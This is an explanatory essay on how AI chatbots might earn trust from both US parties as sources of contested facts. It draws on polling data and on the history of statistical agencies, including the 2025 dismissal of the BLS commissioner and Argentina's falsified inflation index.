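# How AI systems could earn cross-partisan trust as sources of contested facts

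## What cross-partisan trust is and how it is measured

A source of information has cross-partisan trust when supporters of every major political party trust it fairly highly, with only a small gap between them. Few sources in the United States have it. Republicans and Democrats differ widely, for example, over whether to believe the news media. People have recently begun to consult AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok when they disagree about politics, and it is an open question whether both sides will believe the answers. Official statistical agencies are the natural place to look for lessons because they have faced a similar problem for decades: an unemployment or inflation figure usually helps one party and embarrasses the other.

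A contested fact is a question that evidence can in principle answer but on which political camps hold different beliefs, such as whether violent crime rose last year or whether a tariff raised prices. How long prison sentences should be is not a contested fact, because people who agree on every crime figure can still disagree about it. In practice the line is blurry, and Republicans and Democrats differ on which kind of disagreement divides the country. *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked 1,036 US adults whether political division comes from different beliefs about how to solve the country's problems or from different facts about them. Republicans mostly blamed beliefs (62%, against 36% for facts), while Democrats leaned slightly towards facts (52% to 48%).

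The partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of two parties' supporters who trust a source. If 60% of one party and 45% of the other trust it, the gap is 15 points. The gap can mislead if the level of trust isn't also reported, because a source that only 10% of each party trusts has a gap of zero. A gap can also be small because it was measured around the time one party's level of trust passed the other's. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with at least moderate trust in federal agencies rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats, according to AP-NORC. The gap shrank from 46 points to 8 mainly because Republicans were replacing Democrats as the more trusting party.

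### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is whether a source deserves to be believed, not whether people believe it. Holly Rodgers, who reviewed the research on trust for Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, treats trustworthiness as how a source behaves and trust as the result the source hopes for. She draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who called the aim of more trust "stupid" and wanted "more trust in the trustworthy" and less in everyone else.

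Public trust in a source doesn't always match the source's reliability. A government could secretly understate inflation by a point every month, and polls would show the same trust as before for as long as nobody noticed. A careful agency can also lose the trust of half the public because the White House changed hands, even if its methods stayed the same. Chatbots make it easy to trust an unreliable source, since a wrong figure in a fluent paragraph looks the same as a right one.

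Polls measure only trust, so judging trustworthiness takes other evidence. The Statistics Commission, a former British watchdog quoted by Rodgers, named quality and probity as the two components of trustworthiness. Quality means that the figures are reliable enough for their purpose and that the producer explains their weaknesses. Probity means that nobody has amended, hidden or delayed the figures to suit a policy or an argument. An outsider can test quality by comparing early figures with later, fuller ones, and can partly assess probity by asking who sees a number before publication and who can change it. Both tests also make sense for a chatbot, where they would examine how often it is wrong and who can adjust what it tells people about politics.

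Rodgers also distinguishes mistrust from distrust, which people often use interchangeably. She uses "mistrust" for the doubt of someone who is still checking and "distrust" for a settled expectation of being misled. She regards mistrust as healthy, which matters when interpreting polls about AI, because a respondent who believes a chatbot "some of the time" may be someone who checks its answers.

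### An agency's figure and a chatbot's answer

A statistical agency is a public body that mainly produces official figures such as unemployment, inflation or population. To measure the unemployment rate, its staff first define who counts as looking for work. They then survey a sample of households, adjust for people who did not respond and for seasonal swings, and publish the result on a date announced in advance. As more data arrive, they may publish a revision, which is a scheduled correction of the earlier estimate. In a well-run system, the statisticians have professional independence, meaning they choose the methods and decide what to publish and when, without political approval. Everyone gets the same number, with documentation that critics can check for flaws.

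To train a language model, the AI system behind a chatbot, a company adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts well which fragment of text comes next in an enormous collection of writing. Further training pushes the model towards answers that human or automated graders rate highly. When someone types a question, the software assembles one input from the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and, often, web pages that a search tool has just fetched. The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers. The user's history can also affect the answer. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) explains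 that ChatGPT can draw on a memory of earlier conversations, and that even with the memory off, models can often see a user's full name and rough location.

A chatbot with a search tool will probably answer a question about last month's unemployment rate by fetching and repeating the statistical agency's figure. Problems arise when it chooses which comparison to make, which caveat to mention, and whether to bring up the president. An agency makes these choices once, in public, but a Republican in Ohio and a Democrat in Michigan who ask a chatbot the same question may get different answers, and neither can see the other's.

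### Six gaps from one poll

From June 6 to 10, 2025, the polling firm SSRS asked 1,029 US adults about federal statistics, with the unemployment rate, the population count and obesity statistics as examples. It also asked about the government and the media. Here are the party figures:

| Response | Republicans | Democrats | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tend to trust federal statistics | 56% | 57% | 1 |
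| Very little or no confidence in federal statistics | 24% | 26% | 2 |
| Agree that federal agencies' statistics are generally accurate | 46% | 58% | 12 |
| Agree that the agencies' staff are honest and professional | 34% | 53% | 19 |
| Very little or no confidence in the federal government | 31% | 61% | 30 |
| Very little or no confidence in the mass media | 65% | 28% | 37 |

A writer could cite the top row to argue that the parties agree about federal statistics, or the fourth row to argue that the country is divided over them, even though both rows record the same people's answers from the same week.

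SSRS gives a margin of error of 3.5 points for the whole sample, but the margin is larger when comparing parties because each makes up only part of the sample. If each party had roughly 300 respondents, the margin on the difference between them would be about nine points. The one-point gap would then be indistinguishable from zero, while the 12-point gap is probably real and the 19-point gap almost certainly is.

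The answer options account for some of the rest. The question about whether people tend to trust federal statistics had no neutral option, and answers split 53% to 47%. The statements about accuracy and honesty did have one. In the whole sample, 31% neither agreed nor disagreed that the statistics are accurate. On whether the staff are honest and professional, 38% agreed, 41% were neutral and 21% disagreed. So the 66% of Republicans who did not agree that the staff are honest and professional do not all think they are dishonest. SSRS suggests that many people who chose the neutral option did not feel informed enough to respond, which seems right, since most people have never met a government statistician.

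The questions also ask about different things. "Federal statistics" are numbers, while "the people who work for federal statistical agencies" are federal employees, and each party has its own feelings about them. The government in the fifth row was a Republican one in June 2025. SSRS notes that Democrats used to have more confidence in the federal government than Republicans did, and that Republican control of the White House and Congress had reversed this. The near-tie in the top row may hide two opposing effects, with Democrats thinking better of the staff and Republicans thinking better of the staff's bosses. We can't tell from the poll whether it does, but a tie of this kind would not be very stable.

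Even when the question's wording stays the same, the gap depends on which groups are compared. When people were asked whether they tend to trust federal statistics, the parties were one point apart, but liberals (60%) and conservatives (49%) were 11 points apart, and people with and without a college degree were 14 points apart (62% and 48%). A two-party comparison also leaves out independents, who trusted federal statistics less (47%) than either party's supporters did.

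### How many people ask AI about politics

The Algorithms+Elections Project, a group at Princeton University, reports that between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election-related information, depending on how one asks. Neither end of that range is very solid. The project takes the 40% from a report by the civic group NCoC and the Carter Center. It credits the 8% to the Pew Research Center's survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, but the questions that Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, published from that survey include none about elections. Their nearest figure is the 13% of adults who use chatbots to get news. (About half of adults, 49%, use chatbots at all, and 42% use them to search for information of some kind.)

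Results from better-documented 2026 polls still vary almost as widely, because pollsters ask about different frequencies and kinds of use. AP-NORC found that 11% of adults get information about the government from a chatbot at least once a day, up from 6% in 2024, and another 11% do so at least once a week. When AP-NORC asked about a narrower task, where people go first to check whether news about the midterm elections is true, only 4% named a chatbot. For *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), the pollster Change Research asked about plans for a single use. In May, it asked 1,892 registered voters what they were likely to use to learn about candidates, and 15% picked a chatbot.

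Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 adults, is at the high end. About 44% use chatbots to inform themselves about politics at least sometimes, while 56% said they never do. The most common reason, given by 24% of all adults, was to fact-check something they had seen online or heard from someone, which is the use at issue here. But Verasight asked people why they use chatbots this way and offered "never" as one of the answers, and questions worded as if people already do something tend to produce higher estimates of how many do. Online recruitment probably matters less than one might guess, since Change Research recruited its respondents through digital ads and text messages, and its estimate is among the low ones.

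All of these figures leave out people who encounter AI without seeking it out. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results. In AP-NORC's poll, 37% said they go first to an internet search to check election news, nine times the share who go to a chatbot. Many of them must end up reading a paragraph written by a language model, though they would not describe this as asking an AI. For deliberate use, a reasonable estimate for 2026 is that about one adult in five consults a chatbot about government or politics in a given week, and perhaps two in five have ever done so.

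### Trust in AI answers by party

The best figures by party come from Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March. It found that 19% of Republicans, 20% of Democrats and 21% of independents think they can trust AI-generated information "most" or "almost all" of the time. The partisan gap is as small as the one SSRS found for federal statistics, but the level of trust is far lower. AI therefore has only one part of cross-partisan trust as defined above, a small gap between parties, and lacks the more useful part, a high level of trust.

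How low trust in AI appears also depends on the wording of the question. When AP-NORC asked about 15 sources of information about the government, chatbots came last, with 7% of adults trusting them a great deal or quite a bit and 71% only a little or not at all. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), using data from November 2025, found that 5% had "a lot" of trust in information from AI and 45% had "some", or half in total. Trust rose with use, from 20% among people who never use AI in their personal lives to 80% among daily users. NORC interprets this as familiarity building confidence, though people who trust a tool are also more likely to start using it.

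Trust in AI differs slightly more by party when a question mentions politics, but the differences are still not large. In June, Noble Predictive Insights asked 2,585 people how far they trust AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), a news report on the results, gives 39% for Republicans, 34% for Democrats and 28% for independents. (The report describes these people as trusting AI "a great deal", but 57% of all voters chose one of the two lowest answers, so the percentages almost certainly combine the two highest.) Verasight found that 59% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats were uncomfortable with letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate.

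Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Two years earlier, there was no meaningful difference between the parties. In both this survey and the SSRS poll, Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about the information in general but different answers about who produces it.

None of the polls with party figures measured whether people would believe a chatbot that contradicted their own side on a particular contested fact, which is the most important question here. These polls also treat "AI" as a single category, although a Republican who trusts Grok and a Democrat who trusts Claude may have very different products in mind. AP-NORC asked the same question about chatbots and federal agencies but published a party breakdown only for the agencies, so the two can't be compared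 by party. Glauser notes in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (2026) that researchers know far less about public attitudes to AI fact-checking than about attitudes to human fact-checkers. The one-point gap between Republicans and Democrats in Quinnipiac's poll could mean that they judge chatbots by the same standard, but it could equally mean that most of them have not yet had a chatbot tell them something about crime or immigration that they did not want to hear.

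## The US jobs report and the dismissal of its chief statistician

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the US Labor Department, publishes a monthly jobs report, which gives the unemployment rate and the number of jobs employers added or cut. On August 1, 2025, a few hours after a weak report, President Donald Trump accused the agency of rigging the numbers and dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. Whether the accusation was plausible depends on how BLS produces the numbers and how many people would have to cooperate to falsify them.

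### How BLS makes the jobs figure

The report combines two surveys. The unemployment rate comes from Census Bureau interviews with a sample of about 60,000 households, and the jobs figure comes from a survey of employers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note*, the employer survey covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, which have roughly 26% of all payroll jobs outside farming. The household survey counts employed people, while the employer survey counts jobs, so a woman with two jobs is counted once in the first and twice in the second. A self-employed plumber usually appears only in the household survey. The two surveys can therefore move in opposite directions in the same month without anyone having made a mistake.

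Each employer reports how many people it paid in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. BLS starts collecting these reports on the next business day and stops on the Monday before publication, which usually falls on the first Friday of the following month. It then scales the replies up to the whole economy and removes the usual seasonal swings. Employment in education, for example, drops by about 20% at the end of every spring term, which would look like a severe downturn in the sector without the seasonal adjustment.

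New firms are harder to handle, because a sample drawn last year can't include a company that opened last month. When a firm in the sample closes, BLS treats its staffing as if it had changed in line with that of similar firms. This accounts for most of the problem, because jobs at new companies roughly replace those lost at closed ones. A statistical model estimates the remaining difference. The method works well in a steady economy but less well at turning points, such as the recession of 2007 to 2009.

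Many employers also reply late. In 2024, BLS had about 60% of the replies it could expect when it published its first estimate and about 90% two months later, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026), a review of the jobs report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. BLS publishes an early figure and revises it in each of the next two reports because waiting for the 90% would leave the Federal Reserve setting interest rates with information two months older.

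BLS also checks the survey against a nearly full count of jobs, taken from the unemployment insurance records that employers file with their state governments. These records cover about 97% of jobs. In its benchmark revision each February, BLS resets its estimate for the previous March to match the count and adjusts the surrounding months, 21 in all. It normally publishes a preliminary estimate of the revision the preceding August.

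GAO traced one ordinary month through the whole process:

| Published | New information | Jobs added in July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | First replies | 187,000 |
| September 2023 | Late replies | 157,000 |
| October 2023 | More late replies | 236,000 |
| February 2024 | Benchmark to March 2023 | 184,000 |
| February 2025 | Benchmark to March 2024 | 148,000 |

A suspicious reader could have accused BLS of exaggerating in September and of hiding good news in October. GAO chose this month partly because its monthly revision was close to the year's average.

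Even if every surveyed employer replies, a sample gives only a range. At the 90% confidence level, the margin of error on the monthly change in jobs is about plus or minus 122,000, so when BLS reports a gain of 50,000, the true change is probably between a loss of 72,000 and a gain of 172,000. The gain of 73,000 that BLS reported on August 1, 2025, was smaller than this margin, so it was not distinguishable from no gain.

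### Who sees the number, and when

Pre-release access is permission for officials to see a figure before the public does. The main rules for the jobs report are in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985), generally known as Directive 3. The office is the president's budget office and also oversees federal statistics. Under the directive, BLS gives the figures to the president, through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, as soon as they are ready. Anyone else with early access may see them at most 30 minutes before the public does. BLS must announce each year's release dates in advance and give notice of a change in methods at least three reports before it takes effect.

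The directive also separates the release of the figures from the administration's commentary on them. Under the 1985 version, no executive branch employee except designated BLS staff could comment publicly until an hour after release. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) cut the hour to thirty minutes in 2024, citing changes in communication technology. OMB seems not to have changed the rules since. In August 2026, the government's list, *Laws, Policies, and Guidance Relevant to the U.S. Federal Statistical System*, still showed the 2024 version as the one in force.

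BLS keeps early copies of the jobs report locked away. White House economists receive one on the Thursday afternoon before the release, sign a confidentiality agreement and write a summary for the president, AP (2026) reported. Trump broke the rules on the evening of Thursday, January 8, 2026, when he posted a chart from that summary on social media about twelve hours before the release. The chart showed that businesses had added 654,000 jobs since the previous January and that government had cut 181,000. Those totals included unpublished December data and unpublished revisions. "When people give me things, I post them," Trump told reporters.

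A White House official told CBS News (2026) that the post was an "inadvertent public disclosure" and that the White House was reviewing its procedures. A former BLS employee told The American Prospect anonymously that the acting commissioner had phoned the acting chair of the Council of Economic Advisers and threatened to end the White House's early access if it happened again. According to the employee, the two agreed that the problem arose because only the first page carried an embargo label. Every page now carries one, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors executive branch appointees. The group also notes that Trump did something similar in 2018, when he tweeted about an hour before a jobs report that he was looking forward to seeing it. Early disclosure can in principle bring a fine or a prison term, but the directive contains no penalty, and it is hard to see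 who would impose one on a president.

A leak of this kind is unfair because it gives traders who follow the president's account a head start, but it doesn't change the number. To change it, someone would have to alter the figures before BLS finishes them, and the commissioner is badly placed to do that. The commissioner is the agency's only political appointee and doesn't collect replies or calculate estimates. William Beach, whom Trump appointed to the job in his first term, said on CNN after the dismissal that the commissioner first sees the results on the Wednesday before release, after staff have locked them in the computer system.

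A commissioner who wanted a different number would therefore need career statisticians to falsify it, and to keep falsifying it, because each month's estimate builds on the last. The benchmark would also tend to expose the change. Employers file the insurance records with the states for tax purposes, so a jobs figure that BLS had padded would drift away from the count in those records and end in a large downward revision. A commissioner does have slower influence through research priorities, budgets and senior appointments. A determined one could do harm that way over several years, but could not easily raise the jobs figure for July.

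### What the rules protect and what they leave open

These safeguards are in large part a response to how President Richard Nixon's administration treated the BLS. In early 1971, a career BLS official, Harold Goldstein, told reporters that a fall in unemployment was only marginally significant, while the labor secretary was celebrating it. The administration ended the agency's press briefings and moved Goldstein to other duties. Nixon, who suspected a Jewish conspiracy at the agency, had an aide count how many of its senior staff were Jewish. Federal rules separating the release of statistics from politicians' comments on them took shape in the same decade, and the 1985 directive revised those rules.

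Later rules went beyond timing. Directive 1, which OMB issued in 2014, gives statistical agencies four duties: to produce relevant and timely information, to be credible and accurate, to be objective, and to keep people's answers confidential. The Evidence Act of 2018 wrote these duties into law and required OMB to issue a regulation detailing them. Statisticians call it the trust regulation, and it took effect in December 2024. It also applies to the agencies' parent departments, so the Labor Department has to support BLS in its duties as well as refrain from interfering. BLS has had more legal protection on paper since then than ever before, but the president dismissed its commissioner eight months after the regulation took effect.

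He could do so because these rules protect the commissioner's work but don't restrict removal. By statute, a BLS commissioner serves for four years "unless sooner removed", and the president needs no particular reason to remove one. By contrast, a president can remove members of the Federal Reserve Board, who set interest rates partly based on BLS figures, only for cause.

Enforcement is another weakness. An agency that wants an exception to Directive 3 asks OMB, which reports to the president. The chief statistician, who looks after the whole system, also works at OMB. The Congressional Research Service's *The Chief Statistician of the United States* (2026) notes that the law requires this person to be "a trained and experienced professional statistician". Mark Calabria replaced Karin Orvis in July 2025, and Daily Research News' *U.S. Chief Statistician Role Changes Hands Again* (2026) reported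 that Stuart Levenbach had replaced Calabria six months later, without a formal announcement.

A 2026 dispute at the Census Bureau tested statisticians' independence in choosing their methods. The Commerce Department, the bureau's parent, issued a directive restricting noise infusion, which means adding small random changes to published tables so that nobody can work out a particular person's answers. According to The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026), bureau officials said the department wanted to preserve public trust and found the method hard to explain to users. They also described the balance between accuracy and confidentiality as a policy question rather than a technical one. They are partly right, since no formula settles how much privacy a more accurate table is worth. But the officials offered only anecdotes to show that noise had harmed trust, and if the department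 can decide this question for its statisticians, it may decide others too.

### August 1, 2025

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025), released at 8:30 that Friday morning, reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July and that unemployment stood at 4.2%. The bureau also cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs, lowering June's gain from 147,000 to 14,000.

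Trump responded on social media that the numbers were "RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad". He also accused McEntarfer of faking figures in 2024 to help his opponent, Kamala Harris, and cited two corrections as proof, one of about 818,000 jobs and one of 112,000 for August and September 2024. He fired her the same day. His administration has never presented evidence of manipulation.

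The 2024 charge is the easier one to check, and it fails on dates. BLS published the 818,000 in August 2024, as the preliminary estimate of its yearly benchmark. It published the 112,000 on November 1, four days before the election, in a report that showed growth of only 12,000 jobs in October. An agency working for Harris would have had every reason to sit on both. (The final benchmark came to 598,000, so the preliminary one had overstated the error.)

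The revision in the July 2025 report was large but not unprecedented. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the revisions in 482 reports since 1985 and ranked it 28th by size. The average revision over that period was about 79,000 jobs.

A better complaint than Trump's is that BLS's first estimates have lately been too high repeatedly. In February 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) cut its estimate of jobs in March 2025 by 861,000, or 0.5%, before seasonal adjustment. Its benchmark revisions over the preceding ten years had averaged 0.2%. Most of the overstated growth was in President Joe Biden's last year in office, which is roughly what Trump's supporters had been saying. The pattern continued under Trump. Unusual Whales' *Jobs reports revised down in 16 of 20 months, erasing 793,000 jobs* (2026) relays a Bloomberg analysis of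 the period since the start of 2025. If upward and downward revisions were equally likely and each month were independent, at least 16 downward revisions would occur in about one of every 170 such 20-month periods.

The months are not really independent, so the true odds are less extreme, but the pattern still needs explaining. Directive 3 requires the agency to take steps to correct the bias when revisions keep going in the same direction. The Cleveland Fed (2026) found that past benchmark revisions still help predict later ones, which suggests BLS has some room to improve. *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* (Baker, 2026) reports that the latest preliminary benchmark revision is smaller, at minus 79,000 for the year to March 2026.

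These problems concern quality rather than probity, to use the British distinction, and none of them points to dishonesty. The errors made the economy look better than it was, first under Biden and then under Trump. BLS itself found and published them.

### Two confirmation votes

The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer in January 2024 by 86 votes to 8, after unanimous approval in committee (Bloomberg Law, *Senate Confirms Biden Pick to Lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*, 2024). JD Vance, then a senator and later Trump's vice president, voted for her. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of BLS, to replace her, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. A career deputy ran the agency for a year. In August 2026, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47.

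The two votes are poor evidence that cross-party support collapsed. Reuters reported that the second was a single vote on Matsumoto and dozens of other nominees to middle-ranking posts, so a senator who liked Matsumoto but disliked the rest had no way to show it (Mutikani, 2026). Matsumoto had worked at BLS since 2015 and, when nominated, was on loan to the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Erica Groshen, who led BLS under President Barack Obama and is a co-author of the Bloom study, welcomed the choice. Senators did lose the chance to go on record for one particular statistician, as members of both parties had done in 2024.

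A nominee's promises now provide assurance that the rules don't. In the *Opening Statement of Brett Matsumoto* (2026), the nominee promised that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that BLS would announce it in advance with the supporting research. The first test came hours before the confirmation vote, when BLS published the largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal. Matsumoto still took office four days later. On December 4, 2026, BLS reported a loss of 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and cut 78,000 from the two previous months, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Trump Officials in Denial* (2026) recounts, somewhat scornfully, that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, called the report "slightly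 positive" on television. Describing a bad number cheerfully is normal politics, and Directive 3 was designed to allow it, provided the number is published first.

BLS has kept publishing bad economic news since the dismissal, including job losses in several months of 2025 and 2026 and a jump in inflation. These reports are the best available sign that nobody has tampered with the figures since then. But they don't show what the next commissioner would do under pressure, or whether a statistician who finds an awkward error now hesitates before reporting it.

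### What the dismissal may have cost

Bloom and Groshen, with Duncan Hobbs and Michael Strain, tried to measure the episode's effect using the Economic Policy Uncertainty Index, which tracks the share of US newspaper articles that contain terms about economic policy and uncertainty. The index averaged 251.2 in the week before the dismissal and 378.0 in the week beginning that day, a rise of 126.8 points. Only four of the weeks surrounding jobs reports since 1985 had a larger rise.

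Much of that rise had other causes, which Bloom and colleagues spend most of the study trying to subtract. They first estimated how much the index usually moves when BLS announces a revision of a given size. This accounted for about 8 points and left 118.4. Adriana Kugler had also resigned from the Federal Reserve Board that afternoon, so they counted news articles that named either her or McEntarfer. McEntarfer appeared in about 70% of them, which gives 83.4 of the 118.4 points. For an alternative estimate, they took all articles from that week that mentioned uncertainty. Of these 253 articles, 47 (18.6%) also mentioned McEntarfer or BLS, which gives 22.0 points.

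Bloom and colleagues rightly prefer the lower figure. The higher one assumes that nothing else was causing uncertainty that week, but Trump had signed an order setting new tariffs on dozens of countries the evening before the dismissal. Even 22.0 may be too high, because an article that mentions both BLS and uncertainty could just as easily be about the weak jobs report that had just come out as about the firing.

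Bloom and colleagues converted points into dollars using an older estimate that a 90-point rise lasting a month goes with a 1.1% fall in industrial production. They scaled this down to 22.0 points and a single week, then applied the percentage to the whole economy of about $31 trillion, which gives a loss of roughly $19 billion. That is about 27 times BLS's budget for the year of $704 million, and they report it as about $25 of benefit for every $1 spent on the agency. With the higher figure of 83.4 points, the same calculation gives more than $100 per $1.

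That last step is the weakest part of the estimate. Factories and mines make up less than a fifth of the US economy and swing more sharply than the rest of it, so applying their percentage to the whole economy probably overstates the loss. The index also counts newspaper articles, and a shocking dismissal generates many of them whether or not any company changes its plans. The ratio compares the yearly cost of the BLS with the damage from one political act, which more funding would not have prevented. It therefore gives no reason to expect $25 back from an extra dollar of funding.

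Bloom and colleagues answer some of this by saying that they expect doubts about the data to outlast the headlines, and that their estimate leaves out most of the benefits of BLS figures. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the consumer price index, for instance, could cost pensioners or the Treasury about $1 billion. Groshen has an obvious attachment to the agency and McEntarfer commented on a draft, though Hobbs and Strain work at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank. Based on the study, the dismissal probably did some economic harm. The $25 figure is a guess, although Bloom and colleagues show how they reached it and call it a back-of-the-envelope estimate.

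### Did the public stop believing the figures?

The newspapers reacted within hours, but the polls barely moved at first. The American Statistical Association (ASA), the statisticians' professional body, has had NORC ask adults at intervals since June 2025 whether they tend to trust federal statistics. The American Statistical Association's *Federal Data Use and Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2025) includes a survey from three weeks after the dismissal:

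| Tend to trust federal statistics | June 2025 | August 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 57% | 55% | 52% |
| Democrats and leaners | 69% | 65% | 63% |
| Independents | 46% | 40% | 39% |
| Republicans and leaners | 47% | 53% | 46% |

None of the changes from June to September is statistically significant. Republicans' trust in the statistics rose six points in the weeks after their own president called them rigged, but that is within the range of chance for a group of that size. Trust may have changed little partly because few people were paying attention. 42% of adults told NORC that they were not familiar with federal statistical agencies at all.

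Agreement that federal statistics are generally accurate did fall clearly, from 40% in June to 32% in September. It was still 39% in late August, so most of the fall came well after the dismissal. BLS announced a very large preliminary benchmark revision between the August and September readings, which could have contributed, but there is no way to tell from the survey.

Over a longer period, the evidence points to a modest decline. The American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics* (2026) reports that trust went from 55% in June 2025 to 51% in September 2026, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. (The 2025 report gave 57% for the same June, which would make the decline two points larger.) SSRS found a somewhat larger drop, from 53% in June 2025 to 47% in March 2026, which is probably not due to chance. It also found that the share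 with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in federal statistics fell from 27% to 20%, and from 33% to 21% among Democrats.

Polls differ on how far apart the two parties are in their trust in the figures. SSRS found Republicans and Democrats one point apart in June 2025 and three points apart, at 53% and 50%, in March 2026. The ASA series had them 22 points apart in June 2025. Sampling error can't explain such a large difference between the polls. The ASA counts people who lean towards a party as its supporters, which might explain part of the difference, but hardly all of it. In both series, independents are the most doubtful group or close to it. Their trust fell from 47% to 39% in the SSRS poll, the only decline within a party group that SSRS highlights on this question.

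AP-NORC asked about "information" from the federal government, which is broader and more political than statistics, and found steeper falls in trust. The share of adults with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about inflation fell from 26% in 2024 to 18% in 2026. Trust in information about jobs also fell, particularly sharply among Democrats. Independents had already become more mistrustful under Biden and have not shifted under Trump, according to Fortune (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the SSRS result, possibly because the questions were worded differently.

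None of these polls can isolate the effect of the dismissal. Between the first and last surveys, a 43-day government shutdown left the country without an official unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap in the agency's history. The January leak and a year of headlines about revisions followed. My rough estimate, from averaging polls that aren't directly comparable, is that trust fell by about five points, with Republicans' trust changing least. Brookings' *Restoring trust in economic statistics* reports that trust among people who have used federal statistics stayed fairly constant at about 80%.

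### Fewer people answer the surveys

The dismissal threatened belief in figures that were still sound. A slower problem threatens the figures themselves. Between October 2015 and September 2025, the response rate of the household survey fell from 87% to 69%, and that of the employer survey from 62% to 42%, as GAO found. Brookings gives 64% for the household survey in November 2025, just after the shutdown. (The 42% is compatible with the 90% of replies that eventually reach BLS. As USAFacts' *Ask an Analyst* explains, the higher figure counts only employers that have agreed to take part.)

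Fewer replies make an estimate less precise. BLS used to require that its household survey be able to detect a change of 0.2 percentage points in the unemployment rate. In April 2025 it relaxed this to 0.3, although unemployment often moves by only 0.1 in a month and traders act on that. Fewer replies may also cause bias, a worse problem, if those who answer differ from those who don't. A company that is laying off its staff may have nobody left to fill in the form, and the survey would then miss those job losses. Studies of the household survey found little bias, but none covers the period after 2021. BLS has assessed the employer survey for bias but has not released the results, because it considers the methods too limited. GAO has recommended that BLS publish a new assessment. It also wants BLS to make up for the loss of three outside advisory committees, which the Labor and Commerce Departments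 abolished in 2025.

Brookings thinks distrust has probably contributed to the missing replies, but the events of 2025 can't be the main cause because the decline began earlier. According to the American Statistical Association, response rates in federal household surveys fell by 2.5 points a year between 2013 and 2023, against 0.7 points a year before that. People also screen their calls and worry about privacy. The trust polls have much lower response rates. The American Statistical Association's *AmeriSpeak Panel Study of Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2026) lists rates of 2% to 3%. If people who distrust institutions are also more likely to ignore pollsters, true levels of trust are lower than all of the figures above.

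Still, distrust and non-response can make each other worse. Late or missing replies lead to larger revisions, and Trump cited a large revision as proof of fraud. BLS has fewer people to address this, since more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, according to Mutikani. It plans to let households answer online from 2027, but officials warned GAO that a lack of money may delay this.

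## Argentina and Greece: falsified figures and a prosecuted statistician

President Trump dismissed the head of the BLS over figures that nobody has shown to be false. Argentina's government did falsify its consumer price index, for almost nine years. In Greece, a statistician replaced false figures with accurate ones and then spent fifteen years defending himself in court.

### The takeover of INDEC

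A consumer price index measures how fast the cost of living is rising. Each month, price collectors record what a long list of items costs in a sample of shops. Statisticians then average the price changes, weighting each item by its share of household spending. The list of shops must stay secret, because an official who knew it could press those shops to hold their prices down.

*Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) describes how Argentina's government tried to lower the official inflation figure after annual inflation reached 12.3% in 2005. During 2006 it asked the national statistics institute, INDEC, to identify the shops it surveyed, to substitute items automatically so that those with fast-rising prices counted for less, and to use the official prices of price-controlled goods even where the shops didn't have them for sale. Guillermo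 Moreno, the commerce secretary, tried to get the underlying data, which the law kept confidential.

In January 2007, Moreno's assistant, Beatriz Paglieri, arrived at INDEC to check its latest estimates. By February the government had dismissed Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the price index, and given Paglieri her job. Monthly inflation fell from 1.1% in January to 0.4% in February and kept falling in the following months. Over a full year, the January rate would compound to about 14% and the February rate to about 5%.

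INDEC's staff told the public what had happened, so suspicion began almost at once. The institute then stopped publishing several of its detailed price series, so outsiders could no longer check whether the parts added up to the total. It also announced changes of method that it never explained. In September 2007, INDEC altered Mendoza province's inflation rate before publishing it, and the following May it dropped its national index, which had used price data from seven provinces.

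The government saved some money in the short run, because it paid less on bonds linked to the official inflation rate. But its own pension funds held most of those bonds, and lenders charged it much more for new debt. In 2008 it paid 15% interest on bonds it sold to Venezuela.

### Rival indexes

Other people began to measure inflation themselves. PriceStats, a US company that grew out of an MIT project, collected prices from the websites of large retailers. An early version of its index, put online in March 2008, showed inflation about three times the official rate. Cavallo co-founded the MIT project, so he had a stake in the accuracy of its index. Bevacqua produced another index at a think tank, using INDEC's old method. Provinces not aligned with the federal government also kept publishing their own price data, despite pressure to stop. These indexes used different data and methods but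 gave similar results, on average about 10 percentage points a year above INDEC's figure.

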